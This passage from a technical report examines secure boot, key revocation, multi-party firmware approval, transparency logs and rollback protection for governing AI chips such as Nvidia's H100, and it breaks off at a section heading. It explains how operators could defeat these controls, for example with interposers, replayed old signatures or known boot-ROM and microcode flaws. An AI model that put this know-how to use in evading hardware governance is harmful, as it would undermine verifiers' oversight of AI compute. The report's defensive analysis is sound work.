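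Signing the table also fixes which images can be used together, because each header is valid only for the set of images that the manufacturer released together. If the manufacturer signed each image separately, an operator might be able to pair a new main program with an older, weaker helper program that still had a valid signature.

The order of the steps matters as much as the hashes. Caliptra confirms that the table is genuine before using it to find or check any image.

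Caliptra runs the full check after a cold reset, which follows a loss of power. A warm reset keeps the firmware already in memory and skips the check. Skipping it is safe only because the ROM locks that memory against changes. When a running chip updates its firmware, the ROM repeats the full check and also requires that the first-stage code and the keys have not changed since the cold reset. If the new image fails, the chip keeps running the old one.

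### Refusing code and recording code

In secure boot, the device itself decides whether to run the code. Measured boot records a hash of the code and then lets it run, so that someone else can judge it later. The Open Compute Project is an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. Its specification *Hardware Secure Boot* defines the two terms this way and avoids others, such as "trusted boot", because people use them inconsistently.

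The record in a measured boot is usually a single value that the chip keeps updating. Before running the *n*th piece of code, the chip calculates

*r*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *m*ₙ)

where H is a hash function, *m*ₙ is the hash of the new code and ‖ joins two strings. Malicious code can add to this value once it is running, but it cannot remove its own entry, because that would require running the hash function backwards. The earliest code has to be honest, however. If an attacker controls whatever takes the first measurement, every later value may be false.

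Caliptra keeps two such records for its first-stage code. It clears the first at every cold reset or firmware update, so that record describes the current firmware. The second survives updates and reflects everything loaded since the last cold reset. An operator who briefly switched to different firmware and then switched back would leave a trace in the second record. Cutting the power erases that record, though, so a verifier would have to read it regularly and ask about unexplained restarts.

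A verifier needs both enforcement and measurement. A chip with secure boot turned off can look the same from outside as one with it turned on, so enforcement alone proves nothing to a remote verifier. Measurement proves what code ran but does not block it, so it would not stop a smuggler who never reports to anyone from running forbidden code. *Hardware Secure Boot* connects the two by requiring that a chip be able to attest to the settings that control secure boot.

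Caliptra can work in either role. In what CHIPS Alliance calls passive mode, the processor's other boot code loads firmware without Caliptra's approval and sends measurements to Caliptra, which can hold only eight before its own main firmware starts. If the processor exceeds that number, it must disable attestation until the next cold reset, since the record would be incomplete. In subsystem mode, Caliptra starts first and must approve the other firmware before it runs. Subsystem mode suits governance better because passive mode relies on the rest of the processor to report its own code accurately, and the specification lists false measurements from the processor among the threats.

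### A separate chip or a part of the processor

A root of trust can be a separate chip on the circuit board. *Securing the Boot Process*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes one such chip, Google's Titan, which sits on the bus between the processor and the flash memory holding its firmware. When the power comes on, Titan holds the whole machine in reset, checks its own firmware, and then checks the processor's firmware in flash. It releases the processor only after these checks, and the processor then starts from the same flash. Microsoft's Cerberus also sits on this bus. Apple's T2 goes further and supplies the processor's firmware itself.

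This arrangement can protect a processor that lacks adequate security of its own, and a data-centre company can use one design across machines from many suppliers. A verifier who distrusts the processor's manufacturer might also prefer a security chip from someone else.

The weakness of using a separate security chip is the wiring. The chip checks the firmware and the processor later reads it, both over exposed connections on the board. An attacker can insert a small circuit, called an interposer, that supplies the genuine firmware during the check and a modified version when the processor starts, so that even a correctly working security chip approves firmware that never runs. An attacker might also cut the reset wire and start the processor without waiting for approval.

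Caliptra's specification argues for building the root of trust into the processor because reasonably skilled attackers can use an interposer to get around a separate chip, and a built-in root of trust is much harder to defeat. CHIPS Alliance, which publishes the specification, is promoting the built-in kind, but the argument is sound for governance hardware because the operator can work on the board for as long as they like. However, Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, which a state could attempt.

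Even when the root of trust is inside the processor, the firmware usually remains in external flash and has to travel over the bus. The processor therefore has to copy the code into internal memory, check the copy and run that same copy. *Hardware Secure Boot* describes this sequence and adds that no outside connection should be able to reach the internal memory during the check. In 2019, the researchers Trammell Hudson and Peter Bosch showed that on some machines with Boot Guard, a check built into Intel processors, the firmware did not follow this sequence. The processor checked its early firmware but later fetched part of it from flash again, so a device attached to the flash could supply different code the second time.

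FlexHEG's guarantee processor can be separate from the AI chip because a tamper-protected enclosure surrounds both. The enclosure then has to protect the wiring between them.

Neither arrangement can force an operator to accept an update. CHIPS Alliance concedes that a physical attacker can easily defeat update and recovery features wherever the designer puts them, for example by disconnecting whatever delivers the new firmware. A verifier who needs new rules to take effect has to make the chip stop working unless it is updated, as FlexHEG would by requiring an update every three months.

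### What protects the H100

Nvidia's H100 appears to have both kinds of protection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes the product brief for one version, the H100 NVL, according to which a device called the CEC authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start from it, and provides code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. The CEC is probably a separate chip on the card, because its name matches a family of Microchip security controllers that board designers place beside the processor they protect.

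The GPU also has its own checks, which Nvidia describes by generation in an article for developers. The V100, from the Volta generation, introduced firmware authentication with AES, a standard cipher. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, revocation and countermeasures against fault injection. Hopper, the H100's generation, added measured boot and a root of trust on the GPU itself.

AES authentication is weaker than a signature for checking firmware. AES uses the same secret key to create an authentication code and to check it, so every chip that can check firmware also holds the key needed to forge the code. Someone who extracted the key could get their own firmware accepted by any chip that shared the key and relied on this check alone. A chip that checks signatures needs only a public key, which can't be used to forge them. *Hardware Secure Boot* accordingly forbids using secrets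 stored on the device to authenticate firmware.

If both layers of the H100 cover the same firmware, an interposer between the CEC and the flash memory is not enough to load a modified image, because the GPU's own root of trust would still reject it. If some of the firmware depends on the CEC alone, the attack might work on that part. Petrie remarks that public documentation of security in AI chips is quite limited, and it does not show which case applies.

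Petrie is nevertheless fairly optimistic, based on the brief, that offline licensing could be added to existing chips through a firmware update. This would require firmware verification, rollback protection, and non-volatile memory that an attacker cannot easily modify. He infers that the H100 has all three, since rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store the minimum firmware version. On that basis, he estimates that a firmware-only proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six. He does not know how much secure memory is free for recording used licences, and he accepts that physical attacks could defeat the scheme, though perhaps only at great expense across thousands of chips.

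The inference shows that the features exist, but not how well they withstand an owner who wants to break them. The brief describes a product to customers whose interests align with Nvidia's. There is some evidence that Nvidia enforces firmware versions in practice. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that downgrading the firmware on Hopper server boards from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" for systems using Nvidia's confidential-computing features. But this may mean only that Nvidia will not help a customer who tries.

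### Flaws in deployed boot chains

The cryptography in a boot chain rarely fails when designers use it correctly. Attackers have more often found mistakes in the code around it, and whether anyone can fix a mistake depends largely on where it is in the chain.

In April 2018 the researcher Katherine Temkin disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the original Nintendo Switch. The ROM had a USB recovery mode, comparable to OpenTitan's bootstrap mode, that did not properly check the length of data requested by the connected computer. An oversized request overwrote the ROM's working memory and gave the sender control of the chip before the chip had checked any signature. An attacker could therefore bypass secure boot without altering the keys or fuses.

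The factory could correct small parts of the Tegra's ROM by programming patches into fuses, much as the built-in version of OpenTitan allows, but only before a console shipped. Later consoles contained corrected chips, but millions of earlier ones remain permanently vulnerable to the attack. If something similar happened to a governed AI chip, the verifier would have to replace the hardware or go back to relying on guards and cameras.

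OpenTitan responds to this danger by keeping the unpatchable part as simple as possible. Its documentation for the built-in version calls the base ROM "guaranteed" to be free of bugs, which is better read as a goal than a fact.

With Intel's Boot Guard, the computer's manufacturer programs a hash of its public key into fuses, and the processor is supposed to reject any firmware without a matching signature. *Securing the Boot Process* recounts that Hudson found a flaw in 2018 that let an attacker start a machine normally with unsigned firmware. Because the flaw was a logic error in sample firmware that Intel supplied to computer makers, the makers could correct it with an update.

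AMD's mistake was its choice of hash function. Its processors accept updates to their microcode, the internal instructions that define how the processor carries out complex operations. Each update comes with a public key, and the processor hashes this key and compares the result with a stored value. In March 2025 Google's security researchers published the details of a flaw in this step. AMD had used AES-CMAC, which is secure only while its key stays secret, and had taken the key from an example in a NIST publication. Anyone who knew that key could construct a different public key with the same hash and sign their own microcode. A proper hash function would have made this infeasible. To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

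AMD could repair this because the checking routine was updatable. It distributed a new routine with a secure hash function, along with an update that installs the routine before the main processor cores can load forged microcode. But an operator by definition has the administrator access that the attack requires, and an operator who wants to use the flaw has no reason to install the repair. The verifier has to be able to tell which chips have the update and make sure that they cannot be returned to the old version.

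Supermicro builds many of the servers that hold Nvidia's GPUs. Its baseboard management controllers, small computers that let administrators control a server remotely, had flaws involving the table that lists which parts of the firmware to check. Nvidia's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. In September the firmware-security company Binarly reported a way around the fix and a second, similar flaw.

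The controller read a table in the uploaded firmware to find which regions the signature covered. An attacker could add a false table that pointed to untouched copies of the original regions, and put malicious code where the originals had been. The hash matched and the signature verified because the controller checked the copies instead of the malicious code. Caliptra's ROM prevents this by authenticating the table before relying on it.

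Binarly also reported that the second flaw bypassed the root-of-trust feature on Supermicro's controllers, so a malicious image could survive restarts. *Hardware Secure Boot* warns against relying on a check that firmware performs only during updates, since an attacker who gets past it once can stay. Supermicro issued new firmware for both flaws, but if an operator had already installed a malicious image, that image could ignore the update and report success.

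## Who may sign firmware: key revocation, ownership and approval by several parties

Every check in the boot chain tests whether a signature matches a key that the chip accepts, so whoever holds the private keys can change what the chip does. On most chips, only the manufacturer holds them. A verifier who relies on a usage limit needs to know who could sign firmware without the limit, and what happens if someone steals a key.

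### Many keys behind one hash

Public keys are too large to store directly in fuses. An ML-DSA-87 public key is 2,592 bytes and would need 20,736 fuses, while a hash of it needs 384. Caliptra saves more space by hashing a list of hashes. The ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance allows four elliptic-curve (ECC) keys plus either four ML-DSA keys or 32 keys for another quantum-resistant scheme called LMS. The firmware file carries the lists of hashes and the full public keys in use, so the fuses need to hold only a hash of the lists.

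In this way 384 fuses commit the chip to as many as 36 keys. Nobody can add another key later, because the longer list would have a different hash. The manufacturer therefore has to create all the keys before the chip ships, and should keep the spare private keys well away from the ones in use.

Each key has its own revocation fuse. Once the fuse blows, the ROM rejects any firmware signed with that key, and nobody can reinstate the key. If someone steals a key, the manufacturer signs new firmware with the next key, installs it, and only then blows the stolen key's fuse. If it blew the fuse first, the chip would have no firmware it could boot.

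The specification does not describe what happens when the keys run out. Every image needs an ECC signature, so a chip can't start any firmware once all four ECC keys are revoked, even if 32 LMS keys remain. The manufacturer can safely revoke three ECC keys. If someone then stole the fourth, the manufacturer might do better to leave it in service, because the thief would also need an LMS or ML-DSA key. Caliptra's fuse map has room for 16 list hashes, so a manufacturer that had prepared a second list might be able to switch to it.

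Anyone who can blow all the revocation fuses can destroy the chip. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires chip designers to control who may program fuses in the field, but lets them choose the method.

Revocation is less useful against an operator. It protects a chip only after somebody has blown the fuse, and an operator who has bought a stolen key will not install the update that revokes it. Caliptra's boot measurements include the number of the key that signed the current firmware, so a verifier could notice the stolen key in use. They do not include the revocation fuses, so a verifier cannot tell from them whether a chip running good firmware would still accept the stolen key. The main firmware can read the ECC revocation fuses, so a verifier could require a version that reports them.

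An earlier revision of OpenTitan could invalidate a key only in the factory. If a key were stolen, chips made after the theft would reject it, but chips already sold would always accept it. The current design avoids this by leaving the fuses for key states writable.

### Two signatures on the same firmware

Caliptra requires both the manufacturer and the owner to sign its firmware. At a cold start, the ROM takes the owner's public key from the firmware file and keeps it until the power goes off. A chip may also have fuses for a hash of the owner's keys. If someone has programmed them, the ROM accepts only firmware signed by the owner of those keys. If they are blank, the ROM accepts any owner key, so the second signature doesn't restrict who can act as the owner. The chip still includes the owner key's hash in its attestation certificates, so an outsider can see whose key was used.

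Once the owner fuses are programmed, the manufacturer cannot install new firmware without the owner's signature. This partly addresses the operator's fear of a hidden off-switch, because the operator, as owner, can examine each version before signing it. The operator also cannot run firmware that the manufacturer has not approved. In subsystem mode, the keys that check the rest of the processor's firmware come from the bundle that both have signed, so the two parties also decide together who can sign that firmware.

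The manufacturer and the operator hold the two signing keys, and the verifier holds neither. If the manufacturer and the operator are in the same country, their government may be able to order both to sign, in which case the second signature gives a foreign verifier no extra assurance.

The verifier could instead take the owner's place. The manufacturer would program a hash of the verifier's key into the owner fuses, and the operator would then need the verifier's approval for every version. Caliptra's hardware already allows this. The manufacturer would have to program the fuses before delivery, because they can be programmed in the field and the operator could otherwise fill them first. The operator would also lose its own say over the firmware. Requiring all three parties to sign would suit everyone better, but Caliptra supports signatures from only two parties.

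### Changing the owner

In OpenTitan, the manufacturer (the "Silicon Creator") and the owner (the "Silicon Owner") sign different boot stages instead of both signing the same firmware. The Creator stays the same for the life of the chip, but the Owner can sell the chip to someone else.

To transfer the chip, the current owner first sends a command that gives up ownership. A second command makes the chip process a transfer file that supplies the new owner's public keys. The ROM extension carries out both commands at the next start. The new owner also supplies secrets from which the chip derives a new owner identity. According to OpenTitan, the new owner has to trust the Creator but no previous owner, because earlier owners could not change the Creator's stages.

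This does not help a verifier if the operator is the Silicon Owner, because the Silicon Owner controls the bootloader. It helps more if the verifier, or an agency it trusts, is the Silicon Owner and the operator only houses the chip. The operator then cannot replace the bootloader, and someone who buys a smuggled chip cannot take ownership without the agency's help, although they might still be able to run the software already installed.

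Even so, the Creator can sign a new ROM extension with different ownership rules. A verifier has to trust the Creator under any of these arrangements, which is a lot to ask of a rival state if the Creator is one company in one country.

### Requiring several parties to sign

The FlexHEG proposal would divide the Creator's power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that holds a list of *n* named parties with their public keys and accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it.

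Approval by several parties has precedents outside AI. *Strong Federations* (2016) describes updates for a blockchain that a group of participants runs jointly. Once a supermajority has signed, the supplier combines the update and the signatures into one package, which every participant checks before installing. *Supporting Multiparty Signing over Named Data Networking* (2021) gives the example of a firmware upgrade for equipment at a solar plant. The manufacturer's quality department, the site's operating team and the site's owner all sign the upgrade, and each vouches for something different.

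In simplified form, the FlexHEG check is:

```
digest = SHA256(firmware)
approvers = empty set
for (name, signature) in submitted:
    if name is on the list
       and signature verifies with list[name] and digest:
        add name to approvers
accept if approvers has at least k members
```

A set holds each name only once, so a party cannot sign three times and count as three.

Suppose five parties, A to E, are on the list and any three can approve an update. If A defects and signs whatever the operator wants, the operator still needs two more signatures. If A refuses to sign anything, any three of the other four can still approve updates.

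Someone who steals B's key can do as much as B could by defecting, and B may keep signing honest updates without noticing the theft. If A has also defected, the operator has two signatures and needs only one more. The remaining parties can remove B's key by approving a new list, but a chip keeps the old list until it installs the new one.

Spreading the keys makes theft much harder as long as the thefts are independent. If each key has probability *p* of being stolen during the chips' lifetime, the chance of losing at least three of the five is

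10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 5%, this comes to about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a chip that depends on a single key. The benefit shrinks if all five parties use the same model of signing machine, because one flaw could expose every key.

If three of the five parties collude, they can approve anything. They can also make their control permanent, because Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change the list of signers and the number required. The colluders could remove the other two parties or reduce *k* to 1. When negotiating the list, states would need to consider which signers are allied, since three close allies out of five may act together as a majority.

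### When a minority can block a repair

If an update needs approval from *k* of *n* parties, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Raising *k* therefore makes bad firmware harder to approve, but it also reduces the number of refusals needed to block good firmware.

| Rule | Needed to approve bad firmware | Needed to block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
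| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If three of five parties must sign, no minority can block an urgent repair by refusing alone. But the repair has to wait if two parties refuse and a third has lost its key or cannot assemble its signing staff over a holiday. If four of five must sign, two parties can block the repair by refusing.

In the companion report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major states to insist on a veto. Otherwise a coalition could, for example, pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. The report puts the number of votes needed for a veto at *n* − *k*, which is one too few, since the remaining *k* parties could still approve the update.

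The basic design requires every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign. This protects strongly against abuse, but it lets the member most willing to take risks block any new restriction. Repairs also need unanimous approval, so a state secretly exploiting a flaw could delay the fix by objecting.

Petrie and Aarne suggest different signature thresholds for different kinds of update. A full firmware replacement might need a supermajority, while a change to a setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. The chip can enforce that distinction because it can check the range. A lower threshold for urgent repairs would be more dangerous, because a chip cannot check whether new code only fixes a bug.

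The veto becomes even more powerful because FlexHEG firmware would expire, and every chip would lock down if the approvers could not agree on a replacement. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current version. If one signature were enough, an approver could publicly agree to a stricter version while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. If an extension required a majority of three approvers, two of them could refuse to extend and make demands of the third.

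One proposed remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting updates or extensions. The proposal leaves the details to further research.

A different approach is to limit what the signers can do even when they all agree. David Dalrymple's original vision for FlexHEG included rules that restricted future rules, so that no update could, for instance, make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues came to think that key parts of that vision were probably not feasible in early versions. Aarne and Petrie point out that it is hard to write a precise technical test for a principle such as "no update may disadvantage a particular state". A simpler option is a basic set of permitted uses that no update can remove, but if the code that guarantees them had a security flaw, nobody could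 fix it without the operators' cooperation.

### Old approvals do not expire

Petrie and Aarne's published check takes four inputs: the firmware, the signatures, the list of signers and the number *k*. It does not compare version numbers. Suppose A, B and C sign version 7 in January, and all five parties sign version 8 in April because version 7 has a vulnerability. In May, an operator can present version 7 again with its January signatures. The three signatures are still valid, so the check passes, even though no party has defected and no key is missing.

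The consequences are worse if version 8 also removed a stolen key. As long as three of version 7's signers are still on the new list, the chip will accept version 7, which may restore the old list, including the stolen key.

This gap is only in the printed function. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection separately and also suggest licences that state a minimum version. But if someone implemented only the *k*-of-*n* rule, any operator could roll the system back to its weakest approved version.

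### Public logs of signed firmware

If firmware needs approval from only three of five parties, those three can sign a version without the other two knowing. A firmware transparency log is a public, append-only list with an entry, usually a hash of the firmware, for every release. If chips or verifiers accept only firmware that appears in the log, the signers can't use a version secretly.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The tree allows two kinds of proof (Google, 2023). An inclusion proof shows that a particular version is in the log. It consists of the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root, so a proof for a log with 1,000 versions needs only about ten hashes, or 320 bytes. A consistency proof shows that the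 log has grown only by adding entries, without altering older ones.

Suppose A, B and C secretly approve a version 9 without usage limits for a friendly operator. If they leave it out of the log, they have no inclusion proof and the check fails. If they log it, D and E see an entry they do not recognise and can demand an explanation. The same applies to firmware that a manufacturer restricts to a single chip. Approvers could also log extensions of old firmware, which would expose the secret extensions that worry Aarne and Petrie.

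Apple uses a log for Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles AI requests too complex for a customer's own device (Apple, *Private Cloud Compute*). Apple describes the log as append-only and "cryptographically tamper-proof" (quoted in Willison, 2024). According to Apple's announcement, quoted by 9to5Mac, the customer's device checks each server and sends data only if the server can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple also promised to publish every production image for inspection, including the bootloader and the firmware of its security processor.

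According to the copy of Apple's text on ComputerBase, publication can come up to 90 days after the log entry, or when the relevant software updates are released if that is sooner. Until then, outsiders may know that a version exists without being able to examine it. A treaty partner would probably want to inspect the firmware first.

Apple's method works because the servers need the request from the customer's device. A verifier of AI chips needs similar leverage, such as a licence that it will not renew for unlogged firmware. Without that leverage, an operator can run unlogged firmware and ignore the failed check.

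The device itself can also check that its firmware is in the log. The Armored Witness, a small open-source device that monitors logs, stores an inclusion proof beside each piece of firmware. Its bootloader checks the operating system's signatures and proof before starting it, and the operating system then checks the application in the same way. The device needs no network connection at start-up, which would suit an isolated data centre.

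The boot ROM, however, usually has no support for logs. Google's *USB Armory* documents a demonstration on similar hardware that does the log check in a later bootloader because nobody can change the ROM. The documentation calls this an obvious shortcoming. Anyone who can sign a different bootloader can leave the check out.

A possible solution for existing chips is to move the check to the signing machine. Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* suggests a device that holds the private key and signs firmware only after verifying proof that the firmware is already in a log. The chip then performs its usual signature check and needs no support for the log, so this could work with Intel's Boot Guard, for example. But it fails if anyone has a copy of the private key outside the device, so a verifier would want to watch the key being created.

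A dishonest log operator might show different people different logs. D and E would see a list without version 9, while the chip received a valid proof from a second list that included it. Witnesses are meant to prevent this. They are independent parties that compare each new root with the last one they saw. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that a witness signs the new root only after checking the consistency proof. If a chip requires signatures from several witnesses, the log operator would have to corrupt enough of them to maintain the second list. Each party to a treaty could run its own witness.

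Even a log that is run honestly does not stop signers from openly approving harmful firmware, or show that published code is free of hidden flaws. Somebody has to read the source code of each release and verify that it produces the logged binary. The log also does not prevent rollback, because old versions stay in it with valid proofs.

### Signatures that can withstand quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate an ECC or RSA private key from the public key. lowRISC (2026), the non-profit that hosts OpenTitan, notes in its July roadmap that no such machine exists yet. But a chip designed now may still be running in the mid-2030s, and nobody can add a new signature scheme to its boot ROM. If the ROM accepts only ECC signatures, anyone with such a computer could sign firmware for the chip.

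Storing only the hash of a public key would hide the key only until the manufacturer released firmware signed with it, because the firmware file contains the key itself. Each of Caliptra's spare ECC keys would become vulnerable at that point.

Three replacements are relevant to secure boot. LMS and SLH-DSA, the standardized version of SPHINCS+, rely only on hash functions. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The sizes below are in bytes. Those for SLH-DSA cover the range in NIST's standard, and the rest are for the versions that Caliptra uses.

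| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 (not quantum-resistant) | 96 | 96 | No practical limit |
| LMS | 48 | 1,620 | 32,768 |
| SLH-DSA | 32–64 | 7,856–49,856 | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | No practical limit |

Secure boot already fails if its hash function fails, so hash-based signatures add almost no new assumption. This makes them a cautious choice for code that nobody can repair. Three of the largest SLH-DSA signatures, enough for a three-of-five approval rule, total about 150 kilobytes. That size is a minor problem in a data centre but matters more inside a small security chip with little memory.

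LMS is compact but difficult to manage. Each private key is a tree of one-time keys, and the signing machine must record which ones it has used. Signing two different images with the same one-time key can reveal enough to forge a signature on a third. Restoring the machine from a backup could cause this reuse, because the backup's record of used keys would be out of date. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the trees in several signing machines in different places, so that a manufacturer can switch to another tree when a machine fails. Caliptra's tree height of 15 gives 2¹⁵ signatures per tree, and 32 trees allow about a million, which is ample for firmware releases.

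ML-DSA does not need such a record, and its signatures are shorter than SLH-DSA's, but mathematicians have had less time to look for weaknesses in it. Caliptra requires an ECC signature as well as one from LMS or ML-DSA, in case one of the schemes is broken. Someone who broke ML-DSA with an ordinary computer would still have to break ECC, and someone who broke ECC with a quantum computer would still have to break LMS or ML-DSA.

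In 2022, the US National Security Agency published a timetable, called CNSA 2.0, for systems that handle classified and military information. It asked suppliers to support and prefer quantum-resistant signatures for software and firmware by 2025, and to use only those by 2030. Later guidance generally requires new equipment for those systems to comply from 1 January 2027. For firmware, CNSA 2.0 approves ML-DSA-87, LMS and the related XMSS, but not SLH-DSA. NIST's draft plan of November 2024 for federal agencies would end the use of ECC and RSA signatures after 2035. None of this binds commercial AI data centres, but chipmakers that sell to the US government have reason to follow it.

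The current OpenTitan chip, Earl Grey, supports SLH-DSA, which gives it some protection against quantum attack, but it does not meet CNSA 2.0. lowRISC explains that some of the newer algorithms became standards only in August 2024, and that they need larger memories and faster circuits than Earl Grey has. Its successor, Earl Grey 2, will support CNSA 2.0, and lowRISC expects the design work to continue through the first half of 2027.

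## Rollback protection: refusing old firmware that was validly signed

Firmware signatures don't expire, even if they can withstand quantum computers, so an operator who keeps a release from before a usage limit was added can try to reinstall it. Petrie puts this near the top of the list of attacks that offline licensing would have to withstand. The attack requires neither a stolen key nor broken cryptography, so the chip needs a second check besides the signature.

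### The version check

Each release carries a security version number (SVN), and the chip stores a minimum. The chip boots the release only if its signatures verify and

SVN of the release ≥ minimum stored in the chip

According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra refuses firmware whose security version number (SVN) is below the minimum, even if the signature is valid. The signature has to cover the SVN, directly or through a hash, because otherwise an operator could edit the number.

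The SVN is separate from the release number, and Caliptra and OpenTitan each have separate fields for the two. A manufacturer may publish dozens of releases that fix crashes or support new circuit boards, but it raises the SVN only when chips should stop accepting earlier releases, as in this invented example.

| Release | Main change | SVN |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First version | 1 |
| 1.1 | Faster memory | 1 |
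| 1.2 | Repairs a flaw in the licence check | 2 |
| 1.3 | Clearer error messages | 2 |
| 2.0 | Support for a new board | 2 |

Once the minimum is 2, the chip refuses releases 1.0 and 1.1. If release 2.0 crashes, the operator can still go back to 1.3. Checking the release number instead would prevent that, and every small update would use up part of the counter.

The manufacturer decides which changes raise the SVN, and its criteria may differ from a verifier's. A release that lowers a usage limit doesn't fix a security flaw, so the manufacturer might leave the SVN unchanged. The operator could then reinstall the older firmware, with its looser limit, and the chip would accept it. To prevent this, a governance agreement would have to require a higher SVN, or some other minimum, whenever restrictions tighten.

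### Counting in fuses

Chips store the minimum firmware version as a count of blown fuses, so blowing a fourth fuse raises it from 3 to 4. A binary counter would skip numbers, for example from 5 straight to 7, because a blown fuse cannot go back to 0. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* rules out any encoding other than one fuse per step. If the power fails while the chip is raising the count, the count cannot fall, and the chip finishes the update at the next start. The count also stays in the chip when it is sold, so a second-hand buyer or a smuggler gets the same minimum version as the previous owner.

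This method uses up fuses quickly. Caliptra has 128 of them for the SVN of its main firmware. If an AI chip stays in service for six years, the manufacturer can raise the minimum SVN once every 17 days on average.

| Counter | Steps | Average interval over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's main firmware | 128 | 17 days |
| Smallest counter that Caliptra's specification allows | 64 | 34 days |
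| One component, in CHIPS Alliance's sample configuration | 8 | 9 months |

128 steps would be plenty for a governed chip that received an update every three months. Even if every update raised the minimum, six years of updates would use 24 steps and leave 104 for emergencies.

The third row covers the other small processors on a chip. In Caliptra's subsystem mode, one signed manifest lists the approved firmware for all of them, and the manifest has its own 128-fuse counter. A designer can add a counter for each component, but these are short, partly because CHIPS Alliance recommends three fuses for each step. The chip counts a step as taken if any of the three has blown, since a fuse is much more likely to fail to blow than to blow spontaneously. An eight-step counter increased every quarter would run out after two years, and rollback protection for that component would then depend on the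 manifest's counter.

These extra counters are also easy to leave out. If a component has no assigned fuses, the chip logs a warning and skips that component's individual check. A verifier would need to know which component enforces the usage limit and which counter, if any, protects it.

When a counter reaches its maximum, the chip still refuses firmware with a lower value, but it can no longer exclude a flawed release that carries the maximum itself. The manufacturer can then fall back on key revocation, which the Open Compute Project notes can help against rollback. It would sign the repaired firmware with its next key and revoke the previous one, which disables every older release. Caliptra's four elliptic-curve keys allow this three times, but each use leaves one fewer key for replacing a stolen one.

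### Counting in protected flash

OpenTitan's standalone chip, Earl Grey, keeps its minimum versions in flash memory. OpenTitan's *boot_data Struct Reference* shows a record in a special region of flash that holds one minimum for the ROM extension and another for the owner's bootloader. Each is a 32-bit number, which allows more than four billion increases, so the chip will not run out.

The record can occupy either of two flash pages and includes a sequence number. To change a minimum, the chip writes a new record with a higher sequence number and then marks the old one invalid. At start-up it uses the newest valid record. A SHA-256 hash reveals a damaged record but does not stop forgery, because anyone who can write to the page can calculate a matching hash.

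The protection therefore depends on controlling who can write to flash. According to OpenTitan's *SiVal ROM_EXT*, the ROM extension blocks all access to the flash pages reserved for the manufacturer's stages. The owner's code has to request a higher minimum version through the request-and-restart procedure that OpenTitan uses for other privileged changes.

Fuses are safer than flash against an operator who has months to work on the chip, because a blown fuse stays blown even if an attacker controls all the software. Flash can be rewritten, so a bug in the ROM extension might be enough to let an attacker lower the minimum firmware version. Fuses may also be the only choice on an AI chip without its own flash, because an operator could copy the contents of a separate flash chip and restore them later.

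### Installing, testing and only then raising the minimum

If a chip raises its minimum too early, it may refuse the only firmware that works. A careful update goes in this order:

1. Write the new firmware to the spare slot and leave the old firmware in the other.
2. Start the new firmware and test it under a realistic load. If it fails, go back to the old slot.
3. Copy the new firmware to the second slot, and replace the recovery image as well.
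4. Raise the minimum.
5. Read the counter back to confirm the change.

Going back in step 2 works only because the minimum is still low. Recovery images are easy to forget in step 3. A recovery image is a spare, often stripped-down copy of the firmware that restores a device when its normal firmware will not start. If its SVN is below the new minimum, the chip will reject it, and the operator may not find out until they need it. The Open Compute Project therefore advises updating recovery firmware as part of any revocation. It also requires that a failed boot never make a device unrecoverable.

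The Open Compute Project permits separate version counters for recovery and normal firmware, which makes a lockout less likely. But if the recovery counter lags behind, an operator can deliberately choose an old recovery image. This would be a serious gap if recovery firmware could run AI workloads, but harmless if it could only load other firmware.

Designs differ in who performs step 4. On the chip described in Microchip's *Anti-Rollback*, the customer writes the new minimum to OTP memory. This suits a customer who wants protection from outsiders, but an operator who wants to keep the old firmware usable can skip the step.

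Caliptra does not leave this decision to the operator. When its ROM has authenticated main firmware with an SVN above the stored minimum, it has the chip blow the extra fuses, and firmware that runs later cannot do so. The signers therefore control the minimum, and malicious software cannot disable the chip by raising the count. But the old firmware may become unusable as soon as the new firmware first starts, which leaves no time for step 2. A manufacturer can avoid this by releasing the new code twice, first with the old SVN for testing and then with the higher one.

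For individual components, CHIPS Alliance separates a release's SVN from the minimum SVN that the device will accept. A release with an SVN of 10 may set a minimum of 7, which lets the operator go back to versions 7, 8 and 9. A later release can raise the minimum once the new code has proved reliable. Until then, a verifier has to assume that the operator may be running any of these four versions. Caliptra still protects some secrets during this period because it derives certain keys from the SVN, and older firmware cannot calculate the keys of newer firmware.

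Caliptra has a one-bit fuse that switches off the version check, because some data-centre companies prefer to manage versions with a separate security chip. CHIPS Alliance says nobody should set this fuse on production devices, and recommends that the ROM enforce this by checking the chip's life-cycle state. The fuse map in CHIPS Alliance's main specification also allows the fuse to be programmed in the field, so on governance hardware the factory should lock it while it is still blank.

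### The driver that Nvidia could not take back

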